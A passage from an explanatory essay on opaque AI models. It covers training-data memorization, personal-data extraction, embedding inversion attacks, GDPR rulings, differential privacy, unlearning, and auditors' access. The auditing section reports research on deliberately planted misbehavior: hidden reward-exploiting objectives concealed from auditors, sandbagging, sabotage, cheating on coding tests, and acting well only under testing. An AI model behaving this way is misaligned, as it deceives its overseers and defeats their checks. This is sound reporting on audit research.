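Next-word prediction encourages memorization. A model can learn to complete "the capital of France is" from thousands of similar sentences, but no general pattern predicts the digits of a particular person's phone number, so the model can reduce its loss on those digits only by storing them. A spam classifier receives the phone number only as part of its input, while a language model in pretraining is also trained to predict it.

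To measure memorization under controlled conditions, researchers plant canaries in the training data, which are made-up sequences such as "the code is 4829". Carlini and colleagues introduced this method in 2019. After training, they ranked all possible codes by the probability that the model gave them and calculated

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

There are 10,000 four-digit codes. If the model has not memorized the canary, the canary will rank around 5,000th on average, which gives an exposure of about 1. If the canary ranks first, the exposure is 13.3.

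Researchers usually test whether a model has kept real personal data by trying to extract it. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training text of the Pythia models. They prompted each model with the words that came just before each item and counted how often it reproduced the whole item exactly. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. Longer training also increased the rate.

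These rates could understate or overstate the danger. An attacker with better prompts might extract more, but one who already has the preceding text may be able to find the original page online. The harm is clearest when someone has removed the page, because the model still contains the number.

According to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), rare sequences, duplicated examples, larger models and longer prompts can increase memorization or make memorized text easier to extract. Removing duplicates from the training data substantially reduces the risk but is not enough. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), how often personal details appeared in the training data was a poor predictor of how often researchers could extract them from a small Llama model. Extraction rates also differed greatly among seven languages.

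Testing a model only for exact copies of its training data can miss a leak. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* cites evidence that information may remain recoverable after developers block verbatim output, and that how much a model memorizes verbatim doesn't necessarily predict what a person can learn by asking it ordinary questions. For example, a model might never reproduce a sentence from a medical record but still answer correctly when someone asks what illness the patient has.

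*Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) applies these tests to models that learn to predict DNA sequences, which have an alphabet of only four letters. The researchers planted canaries at different rates of repetition, then checked how predictable the canaries had become, whether the model would reproduce them, and whether an attacker could tell which sequences had been in the training data. This last kind of attack, called membership inference, can do harm by itself. If a model was trained only on cancer patients' data, learning that someone was in the data reveals their diagnosis. Results from ordinary language models may not carry over to genomic ones, because genomic training sets are far smaller than those for text and a single sequence can identify a person.

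### The déjà vu test for image encoders

An image encoder such as SimCLR outputs lists of numbers, so nobody can prompt it to reproduce a photograph. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) tested for memorization another way. They cut a piece showing only background out of a training photograph and checked whether the encoder's representation of that piece revealed what was in the rest of the picture.

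A correct guess doesn't prove memorization, because a model can guess a basketball from the basketball court around it. The researchers therefore divided ImageNet into three parts and trained one encoder on part A and another on part B. For a photograph from part A, they ran the background piece through both encoders and looked up the most similar pictures in the third part, whose labels they knew. If those neighbors were mostly black swans, the guess was "black swan". Ordinary correlation could explain a right answer from both encoders, but if only the one trained on part A led to the right answer, it had probably memorized the photograph.

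After long training with the VICReg method, more than 15% of the photographs fell into this memorized group. The opposite result, where only the encoder that had never seen the photograph led to the right answer, can happen only by chance, and it occurred for less than 5%. Meehan and colleagues concluded that the encoder had memorized at least 10% of its training set in this sense. For the 1% of photographs on which the neighbors agreed most, the guesses were right nearly 95% of the time. In some cases the neighbors showed the correct species of badger, European or American, although ImageNet has only one label for both.

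These results make sense because training rewards the encoder for giving similar representations to patches from the same photograph, such as a patch of water and a swan. If nothing in the water suggests a swan, the encoder can match the two only by memorizing that particular patch of water.

The comparison with supervised learning mostly supports this explanation. The déjà vu score is the difference in accuracy between the two encoders, each measured on the fifth of the photographs where its neighbors agreed most. The score was 8.9 points for a network trained with labels and more than 30 for VICReg and Barlow Twins. But it was only 10.0 for SimCLR and 8.0 for BYOL, which are also self-supervised, so the choice of method matters more than the absence of labels.

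Developers would probably not notice this memorization in their usual tests. A common check for overfitting measures the gap between a linear classifier's accuracy on the encoder's training images and its accuracy on new ones. When Meehan and colleagues extended VICReg's training from 250 to 1,000 passes, the déjà vu score tripled, but the accuracy gap changed by only a few points. With larger training sets, the gap shrank by more than half, while the déjà vu score stayed about the same. Changing one setting in VICReg's loss greatly reduced memorization with little effect on accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to change it.

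The risk is probably lower in practice than in the main tests, because an attacker needs a piece of the original photograph and because those tests used the output of the projection head, which engineers normally discard. Scores were much lower in the layer before the projection head, although the researchers could still reconstruct some training images from that layer.

*Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) points out that the test also needs labeled images similar to the training data and works only for methods that use cropping. The paper defines memorization in terms of representations, which every encoder produces. As its title indicates, memorization can also help the models built on an encoder, so removing it may make those models perform worse.

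### Recovering text from embeddings

An encoder can also expose data that were never in its training set. Some organizations store only the embeddings of their documents because they believe this protects the text. Their belief is understandable, since a person can't interpret a list of 1,536 unnamed numbers.

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), by Morris and colleagues, treats recovering the text as a search. Given an embedding e and an encoder φ, the attacker looks for the text x̂ whose own embedding points most nearly in the same direction:

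x̂ = arg maxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

Nobody can try every possible text, so vec2text, a method for recovering text from its embedding, uses two trained networks. The first guesses the text from the embedding. The attacker runs the guess through the encoder, and the second network uses the difference between the two embeddings to revise the text. The encoding and revision repeat until the match stops improving. The attacker doesn't need to know what any of the numbers in the embedding stand for. At its best, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly.

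*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested the method on newer commercial encoders, with texts of 60 to 80 characters and at most five revisions. The table shows the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Encoder | General instructions | Health-related instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base (open) | 11.1 | 14.8 |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 18.5 | 31.6 |
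| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 24.5 | 47.4 |

This version of the attack used a simpler search and different texts, so the lower figures are not evidence that encoders have become safer since 2023. Nor are the health figures evidence that medical records are especially exposed, because the texts were questions people might ask a chatbot. Many of these follow stock phrasings such as "What are the symptoms of", which are probably easier to guess. The researchers also did not measure how often the attack recovers names or numbers, which matter most for privacy.

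However, training the attack's two networks for OpenAI's encoder took only about 62 hours on five graphics processors. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes an attack that doesn't need new training for each encoder. Its reconstructions are less exact, but on emails from the energy company Enron they revealed sensitive information more than 80% of the time for every encoder tested. An attacker who doesn't know which encoder produced some stolen embeddings may be able to translate them into a known format first, as vec2vec does.

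Autoencoders such as Deep Patient include a decoder, which approximately reconstructs the input from its representation. If a hospital shared the 500 numbers that represent each patient, the patients' privacy would depend on nobody else having the decoder or being able to train a similar one.

### When the law treats a model as anonymous

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. If a trained model is anonymous, its owner can store and share it without regard to the GDPR. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, set out when a model counts as anonymous.

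According to the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person in the data: that someone can extract personal data directly from the model, and that the model outputs personal data in response to queries, whether or not anyone is trying to obtain it. Regulators should consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. A model on the open internet therefore needs to withstand more than a model that only a company's employees can reach.

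Because the test applies to every person, a low average rate of leakage is not enough. A model that reveals one phone number out of a million still fails the test for the person whose number it is. The opinion doesn't specify what probability counts as insignificant. The EDPB asks regulators to look at how developers chose and filtered the data, whether they used methods such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted known attacks. It adds that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested, which is close to Müller's point about deep opacity.

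The ruling also affects companies that reuse models. If a developer used personal data unlawfully but the finished model is truly anonymous, the developer's violation does not make someone else's later use of the model unlawful. If the model still contains personal data, a company that deploys it should have checked whether the developer obtained the data lawfully. As with inherited flaws, the company may have little information for this check.

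Some regulators disagree. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information argues in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models store no personal data. A model breaks a name like "Mia Müller" into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learns how likely each fragment is to follow others. On this view, that "ller" often follows "Mü" is a fact about the German language, not about Mia Müller. The Danish regulator had reasoned similarly in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

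The argument that a model keeps no information about people because it stores text only in fragments is weak. A text file also stores a name in small pieces, as letters, but it still contains the name because someone can put the pieces back together. A model that correctly completes "Mia Müller's phone number is" has likewise retained information specific to her.

The Hamburg paper is better on extraction attacks. The regulator argues that an output may match the training data by coincidence, that confirming a match requires access to the training data, and that attacks take expertise and might be illegal, so they may not count as means that people are "reasonably likely" to use. Coincidence is plausible for a common name, but hardly for a ten-digit phone number. A stalker can also confirm a number without the training data, by calling it. Subramani and colleagues needed little expertise,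 since they only had to prompt the models with the preceding text. The regulator had described such reproduction as something seen in fine-tuned models, but Pythia had only been pretrained.

The two views differ less in practice than they seem to. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information accepts that people can demand access, correction or deletion for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. Germany's federal regulator treated the matter as unsettled and held a consultation on personal data in AI models (2025) that started from the EDPB's opinion.

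In November 2025, the European Commission proposed substantial changes to the rules, although Müller had written that March that he would be surprised by any within ten years. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organization that can't reasonably identify the person, even if someone else can. Mondaq's *Europe Recalibrates* (2026) reports that the EDPB objected and that a leaked draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, dropped the new definition in February 2026.

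A September draft revived part of the idea. According to Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, the draft left the definition alone but exempted organizations that hold pseudonymized data (data with codes in place of names) and can't identify the people. The Council agreed its position on October 21. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the position keeps the existing definition, while The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) describes it as narrowing the definition. Both may be right in substance, since an exemption can narrow a law's reach without changing its definitions.

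The Council's text would also make it easier to train models on personal data. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), says companies would no longer need consent, because the law would presume that they have an overriding "legitimate interest" in using the data for AI. The Council added a reference to people's right to object, but noyb dismisses this because the right already exists. None of this was law by late October, when the European Parliament had yet to adopt a position. If passed, the text would reduce the legal importance of informed consent without making models less likely to leak personal data.

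### Differential privacy

None of the tests so far can rule out that a new attack will succeed where earlier ones failed. Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, avoids this problem by limiting in advance how much any one person's data can affect the result.

Müller describes a version for surveys. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have used an illegal drug. Each person secretly tosses a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails answers "yes" or "no" at random. A user then has a 75% chance of saying "yes", and a non-user has a 25% chance. Because a user is only three times as likely as a non-user to say "yes", one person's "yes" proves little about them. But if 40% of all answers are "yes", the share of users must be about 30%, because 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.40.

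The general definition compares two data sets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A random procedure M, such as the training of a model, is differentially private if for every set S of possible results

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result, so a small ε means strong privacy. A second number, δ (delta), allows for a tiny chance that the limit fails. In the survey, δ is 0 and ε is about 1.1, since e^1.1 is about 3.

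Suppose a hospital trains a model with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, and an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular patient's record was in the training data. Since e¹ is 2.72, studying the model can raise the odds from 1:1 to at most 2.72:1, or a probability of 73%.

| ε | e^ε | Highest probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

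To train a neural network with differential privacy, engineers calculate separately how each person's data would change the weights. They shorten any change that exceeds a fixed length to that length, add up the changes, and add random noise before updating the weights. With a limit of 1, for example, a change of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The proof of privacy depends on the limit, the amount of noise, how the examples are sampled and the number of updates, but not on what the network has learned.

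This is why differential privacy works for opaque models. Nobody has to know what any weight represents, because the inequality covers every possible result of training. It also covers anything an attacker later calculates from the model, even with data from elsewhere or methods that nobody has invented yet. A promise about privacy can therefore still be justified despite deep opacity, but it has to be about how much a person's participation can reveal. Müller describes a guarantee that no method can lead back to private data, which is too strong.

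The main drawback is lower accuracy, especially on rare cases. Suppose each patient can contribute at most 1 to an update and the noise is typically about 5. A pattern shared by 500 patients can add up to 500, so the noise hardly matters, but one shared by only three adds up to at most 3 and gets lost. Those three may have an unusual disease that doctors most need help with. Repeating the update many times averages out some of the noise, but every update uses up more of the privacy budget. To preserve accuracy, developers of large networks often accept values of ε such as 8. The formal guarantee is then very weak, as the table shows, even if known attacks still fail.

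Contrastive learning makes differential privacy harder to apply. SimCLR's loss compares all the photographs in a batch, so one person's picture affects the changes calculated for everyone else's, and engineers can't simply limit each picture's contribution separately. The prospects are better for language models. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* cites work showing that large pretrained models can learn effectively under differential privacy. But if a hospital applies it only when fine-tuning a public model on its patients' data, the people in the original pretraining text get no protection.

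The guarantee also doesn't stop a model from learning facts about groups, whatever the value of ε. If a model learns that people with certain shopping habits tend to have diabetes, it can infer that a particular shopper has diabetes even if her data were never used. Much of Müller's concern about profiling is about such inferences.

The privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. Many systems limit the influence of each document, but ten documents may mention the same person's illness. The guarantee for all ten together can be as weak as 10ε. With ε = 1, the factor can then rise from about 2.7 to e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

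Finally, the guarantee protects only the training data, not the inputs that people supply later. An encoder trained with perfect privacy would still turn a new email into an embedding, and an attacker could try to recover the email from it.

### Machine unlearning

Differential privacy has to be in place before training. If a person asks a company to delete her data after training, as the GDPR sometimes allows, the company can erase her record from its files, but the model has already learned from it. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the record's influence from the model.

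The surest way to remove a person's record from a model is to delete it from the training data and retrain from scratch, but this takes far too much computation to do for every request. Another method divides the data into, say, ten equal parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers, for instance by a vote. After one request, engineers have to retrain only the model that used that person's data, which takes about a tenth of the computation. Most of this saving disappears when requests come in batches. Twenty requests scattered at random would affect about nine of the ten models on average, since 10 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 8.8.

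This works less well for unsupervised encoders than for classifiers. Engineers can count the votes of ten classifiers because all ten use the same labels, such as "cat", but the numbers in an embedding have no shared meaning across separately trained encoders. Averaging the two embeddings of "kitten" from the search example, (0.9, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.9), gives (0.4, 0.5), which needn't represent "kitten" in either system. Engineers could keep all ten embeddings side by side, but the result would be ten times as long.

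Other methods adjust the existing model without retraining it from scratch. They may train it to do worse on the text it should forget, or edit its weights as in the methods for changing a stored fact. The goal is a model indistinguishable from one trained without the data. To check this directly, engineers would need to train that second model for comparison, which these methods are meant to avoid.

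In practice, developers check whether personal information has been removed from a model by testing whether the model still reveals it. If someone asks for Mia Müller's phone number and the model declines to answer, the number may be gone, or the model may have learned only to withhold it. A different wording, another language or further training could bring it back. Nobody can look up whether the number is still there, as they could in a readable database, because nobody can read the model's weights.

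Membership inference doesn't settle the question either. The EDPB's opinion cites a 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues whose title states that such attacks "Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data". A model may give a sentence a high probability because its training data contained that sentence or because it contained many similar ones. Telling these apart requires knowing what probability the model would have given the sentence if it hadn't been trained on it.

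Even complete white-box access to a model might not reveal whether a particular person's data was used to train it. Suppose a hospital's model stores only the average age of three patients, who are 30, 40 and 50. The average is 40 with or without the 40-year-old, so inspecting the model could not reveal whether the hospital used her data. Neural networks are far more complicated, but training them on different data could in principle also produce the same weights.

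A company that wants to prove it has deleted a record therefore needs evidence about the training process, such as code and logs showing that it retrained the model without that record. This evidence would cover only the retrained model, not the old embeddings in customers' search indexes or copies of the old weights that people had downloaded.

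## What auditors can find out, and with what access

"Transparency" can mean disclosure of how developers made a model, such as its training data and the tests they ran, or an understanding of how the finished model works. For example, a hospital that has retrained its model without a patient's record can prove this with training logs, but the logs don't show what the new model has learned.

### Disclosure without understanding, and the reverse

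Deep Patient's developers already had the training procedure and all the data, so more disclosure would not have helped them understand the model. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the same training data can produce many different models, so an auditor usually can't work out a system's behavior from the data alone. The training procedure isn't enough either, because the random seed also affects the model, as the experiment with 12,600 models showed. An auditor who also had the seed could perhaps reproduce the model exactly, but that would not explain its behavior.

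Auditors can also understand a model without its developer disclosing the training data. OpenAI released CLIP's weights but not its training images, yet Kauffmann and colleagues could still find and remove the channels that made it rely on printed text. However, they could not determine from the weights whose photographs OpenAI had used or whether it had permission.

### What each kind of access can show

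*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditors' access into four kinds. With black-box access, auditors choose inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each token. White-box access lets auditors see the weights and internal activity and train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results. Auditors can also learn from conversations with staff, which the table lists separately.

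| Access | Questions it can answer | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Does the model fail on these inputs, and how often? | Why does it fail? Is there a rare trigger? |
| Grey-box | How close was the model to giving another answer? | What led to those probabilities? |
| White-box | What information does the model represent? Which abilities return after a little more training? | Which training examples are responsible? |
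| Data and documents | Do the data include private, illegal or poisoned material? What did the developer test? | How does the finished model behave? |
| Staff | Why did the developer make a certain choice? Which problems did nobody write down? | What do the staff themselves not know? |

An auditor with black-box access can prove that a model fails by producing a failure, but she can't rule out failures she hasn't found. Suppose she sends 3,000 ordinary queries and finds no failure. If the model failed on one such query in 1,000, she would have only about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of seeing no failures, so the true rate is probably lower. But this estimate applies only to queries like hers. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in ordinary queries, sending more of them won't reveal the backdoor.

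An auditor with a model's weights can search for failures much more efficiently than one who can only submit inputs and see outputs. A color photograph 224 pixels wide and high consists of 150,528 numbers. An auditor without the weights needs 150,529 queries to learn how each number affects the output by changing one at a time. An auditor with the weights can calculate all these effects in a single backward pass through the network, then change the image in the direction most likely to cause an error.

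Casper and colleagues also argue that white-box access can provide evidence that a failure is absent. Their example is a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. The logic is sound, but I doubt that auditors would often get this result, because a capable language model almost certainly represents a political view that the user has just stated. As with any probe, the classifier's success wouldn't show whether the model uses that information.

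An unsupervised encoder's output is the representation itself, so even an auditor who can only query the encoder can train probes and compare neighbors. The test that de Jong and colleagues used to find hospital signatures in pathology encoders requires only representations and labeled images. BiLRP requires the weights. The déjà vu test for memorization requires the training photographs and a second encoder trained without them, which usually only the developer can supply.

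Cen and Alur view black-box audits more favorably. Such audits test the actual system, work on any type of model and don't expose trade secrets, so they treat black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have. They describe an audit as a statistical test that needs a starting presumption set by law. If the system is presumed acceptable, the auditor has to find enough failures to overturn that presumption. If it is presumed unacceptable, the developer has to show that failures are rare, and 3,000 queries without a failure might be enough.

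Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues less than it seems. Both groups accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or practices. Cen and Alur mainly doubt that auditors often need access to the entire training process. Whether auditors with deeper access actually find more is a more important question, and researchers have since tested it.

### A model with a hidden objective

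To measure how well auditors do, researchers need a model whose flaw they already know. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human judges. The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about the quirks of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these quirks. It also began to exploit others described only in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general objective of getting high scores. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this objective.

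Four teams who knew none of this looked for anything concerning. The three with access to the weights and training data all found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders to look for relevant internal features, prompts designed to expose concerning behavior, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it. This is only weak evidence that deeper access helps, because there were just four teams. It also doesn't show how much the weights and the data each helped, since the successful teams had both.

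People can play such a game only once, because afterward they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a repeatable version in which an AI agent replaces the human team. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to the agent's success.

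Searching the data probably worked so well because the invented documents described the quirks in plain English. An auditor could not have learned from the captions in CLIP's training data that the model would recognize garbage trucks by a logo. The game therefore tests whether auditors can find an objective that someone planted and wrote about, which is likely to be easier than finding a flaw that nobody intended.

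### Broader tests of auditing tools

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *AuditBench* with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They trained the models on either example conversations or documents describing the behavior, and combined each method with two ways of training the model not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any was right.

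| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer the auditor has begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In each, a helper model generates many varied prompts, and without the helper model the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four points on models with the stronger training against confession. Honesty steering did badly partly because the steered models admitted to misbehavior they didn't have, and the agent then pursued these false leads.

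Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall. They helped in one case, where the agent found a model's opposition to AI regulation in eight of 16 attempts, up from one. Three other tools raised the number to 14 or 15. In another case, a model had learned to cheat on programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed it.

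These results are stronger evidence against current interpretability tools than against white-box access itself. The sparse autoencoders came from the original Llama model, so they may have lacked features for the planted behaviors. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable agent might have made better use of the clues. Casper and colleagues list further training among the main benefits of white-box access, but the study didn't test it as an auditing tool. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors looked for models that hid their abilities. They classified one of five models correctly, and two of five once they could train the models.

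The best black-box tools also require more access than ordinary customers usually get. One such tool has the model complete the user's side of a conversation, which *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes as a non-standard form of access. Auditors could not use it if the developer gave them only the public chat window.

A larger problem is that success depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behavior. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models in AuditBench and 22.2% on the hardest. The easiest had learned their behavior from documents, as had the model in the original game. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model talks about its planted bias and how often a black-box audit finds it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether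 a tool that helps with planted behaviors also helps with natural ones. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), current tools for reading a model's internal activity have not clearly helped auditing agents.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tested a light version of the audit it runs before releasing a model. A researcher and an automated agent examined five models, three of which the company had trained to sabotage its work. The researcher classified all five correctly within two hours, but the agent identified only one of the saboteurs in its own report.

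The agent had summarized about 2,100 conversations using averages, which hid the incriminating ones. If 20 of 2,100 conversations score eight points higher than usual, the average rises by less than 0.1. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

These saboteurs did not try to hide. A model that recognizes a test can behave well only while it is being tested, so good test behavior is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) acknowledges this problem in its own results.

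### What developers have to disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which researchers at Stanford and other universities published in December 2025, scores companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average score was just over 40, down from 58 in 2024, partly because of new and stricter indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Training data is one of the weakest areas of disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the index, gives OpenAI no credit for disclosing how it acquires data, presumably because its answer was too vague. OpenAI had named the public internet, partner companies, and its own users and trainers as sources. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists web crawling, Anthropic's own products, licensing, human annotation and data the company generates itself.

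The index measures only how much companies disclose. IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean that anyone understands how its models work, or that they are safer than OpenAI's.

The European Union's AI Act makes some disclosure compulsory. Since August 2025, it has required companies that release general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, which regulators can request, and to give businesses that build on a model the information they need. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. For models released before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

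Under the Commission's template for the summary, companies have to list the main public data sets and describe their other sources. For data collected from the web, they have to list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, though small companies can give a shorter list. A newspaper can use this list to check whether a developer took a lot of its content, but a person whose phone number appears on a small website probably can't learn anything from it.

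The technical documentation must describe what the developer designed the model to optimize. For a pretrained language model, this is mainly the probability of the next token, which reveals almost nothing about what the model has learned. The documentation is still useful, because a hospital that can see how the developer chose the data knows better which problems to test for.

Developers of the most capable models must test them for serious risks. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply and calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the code for not defining "appropriate", and proposes black-box access for minor updates and white-box access for models far more capable than earlier ones. The code suggests at least 20 business days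 for most evaluations, but two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week, which leaves little time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly queried models remotely. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had access to a version without the usual safeguards and to the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report.

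In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced much broader access for six METR staff. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Apart from these restrictions, Anthropic staff can talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

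Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may publicly dispute a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which reviews the risk of biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organizations with different tasks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. Goodfire will analyze models' internal activity during training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish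 findings. Depending on the task, evaluators can see source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Requiring confirmation or independent evidence keeps rumors out of the reports, but it also makes it harder to publish problems that the staff know about and nobody has written down.

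Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says that only two of the four organizations seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programs exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees beyond those it has already approved.

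Both programs should make it much harder for a company to conceal a problem it knows about, but they do less to reduce opacity. Employee-level access can at best teach outsiders what employees know, and Anthropic's own interpretability team can explain only part of what the company's models do. Goodfire's task deals most directly with how the models work.

### Developers' reasons for withholding access

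Developers object to deeper access mainly because it could leak trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Carlini and colleagues showing that even output probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. In next-token prediction, for example, the scores f(x)·g(y) for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens all depend on the same d numbers from the encoder. An outsider who collects enough complete lists of scores can find d by calculating how many of the lists are linearly independent.

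Leaks can also help criminals, for instance by revealing weaknesses in a model's safeguards, and evaluators are a possible target. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems in 2026. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

These are good reasons not to send every auditor the weights, but auditors can do white-box work without a copy. Casper and colleagues describe systems that run an auditor's analysis on the developer's servers and return only the results. Developers can also host auditors in a secure room, much as nuclear facilities host international inspectors. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers. If 2,000 employees can already see a secret, admitting six evaluators raises the number of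 people who could leak it by 0.3%. That figure somewhat understates the added risk, because an evaluator who works with several companies may carry ideas from one to another.

Supporting evaluators also takes staff time and can delay a release. This is a serious burden for a small developer, but developers that spend billions on training have little excuse for not providing that support.

The risk of misuse justifies redacting some details from a public report, but not withholding them from a trusted evaluator. Redactions are a harder problem when they remove evidence about a model's risks. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to those risks. Readers of the redacted report then have to trust the evaluator's judgment, and Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing*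 (2026) notes that access is still at the developer's discretion, and that access to model internals, source code and training data is highly limited.

Anyone can run white-box tests on models with public weights, such as Kimi K2.5, and there is no longer a risk of leaking the weights. The training data may still be secret. Developers have one good reason to be cautious about sharing it, since it can contain personal information that auditors don't need to read. They could let auditors search the data on the company's servers and see only the matching passages, which would be enough to check whether a particular phone number was in the training text.

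## How engineers can work with models they do not understand

Even people with full access to a large model can explain only part of what it has learned. Hospitals, airlines and software companies still have to decide whether to use such models, and philosophers disagree about how much these organizations need to understand before using one.

### Is understanding necessary?

*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) responds to a skeptical argument about computer simulations. A large simulation has more steps than any human could check, so if people are justified in believing a result only after checking every step, nobody is justified in believing its results.

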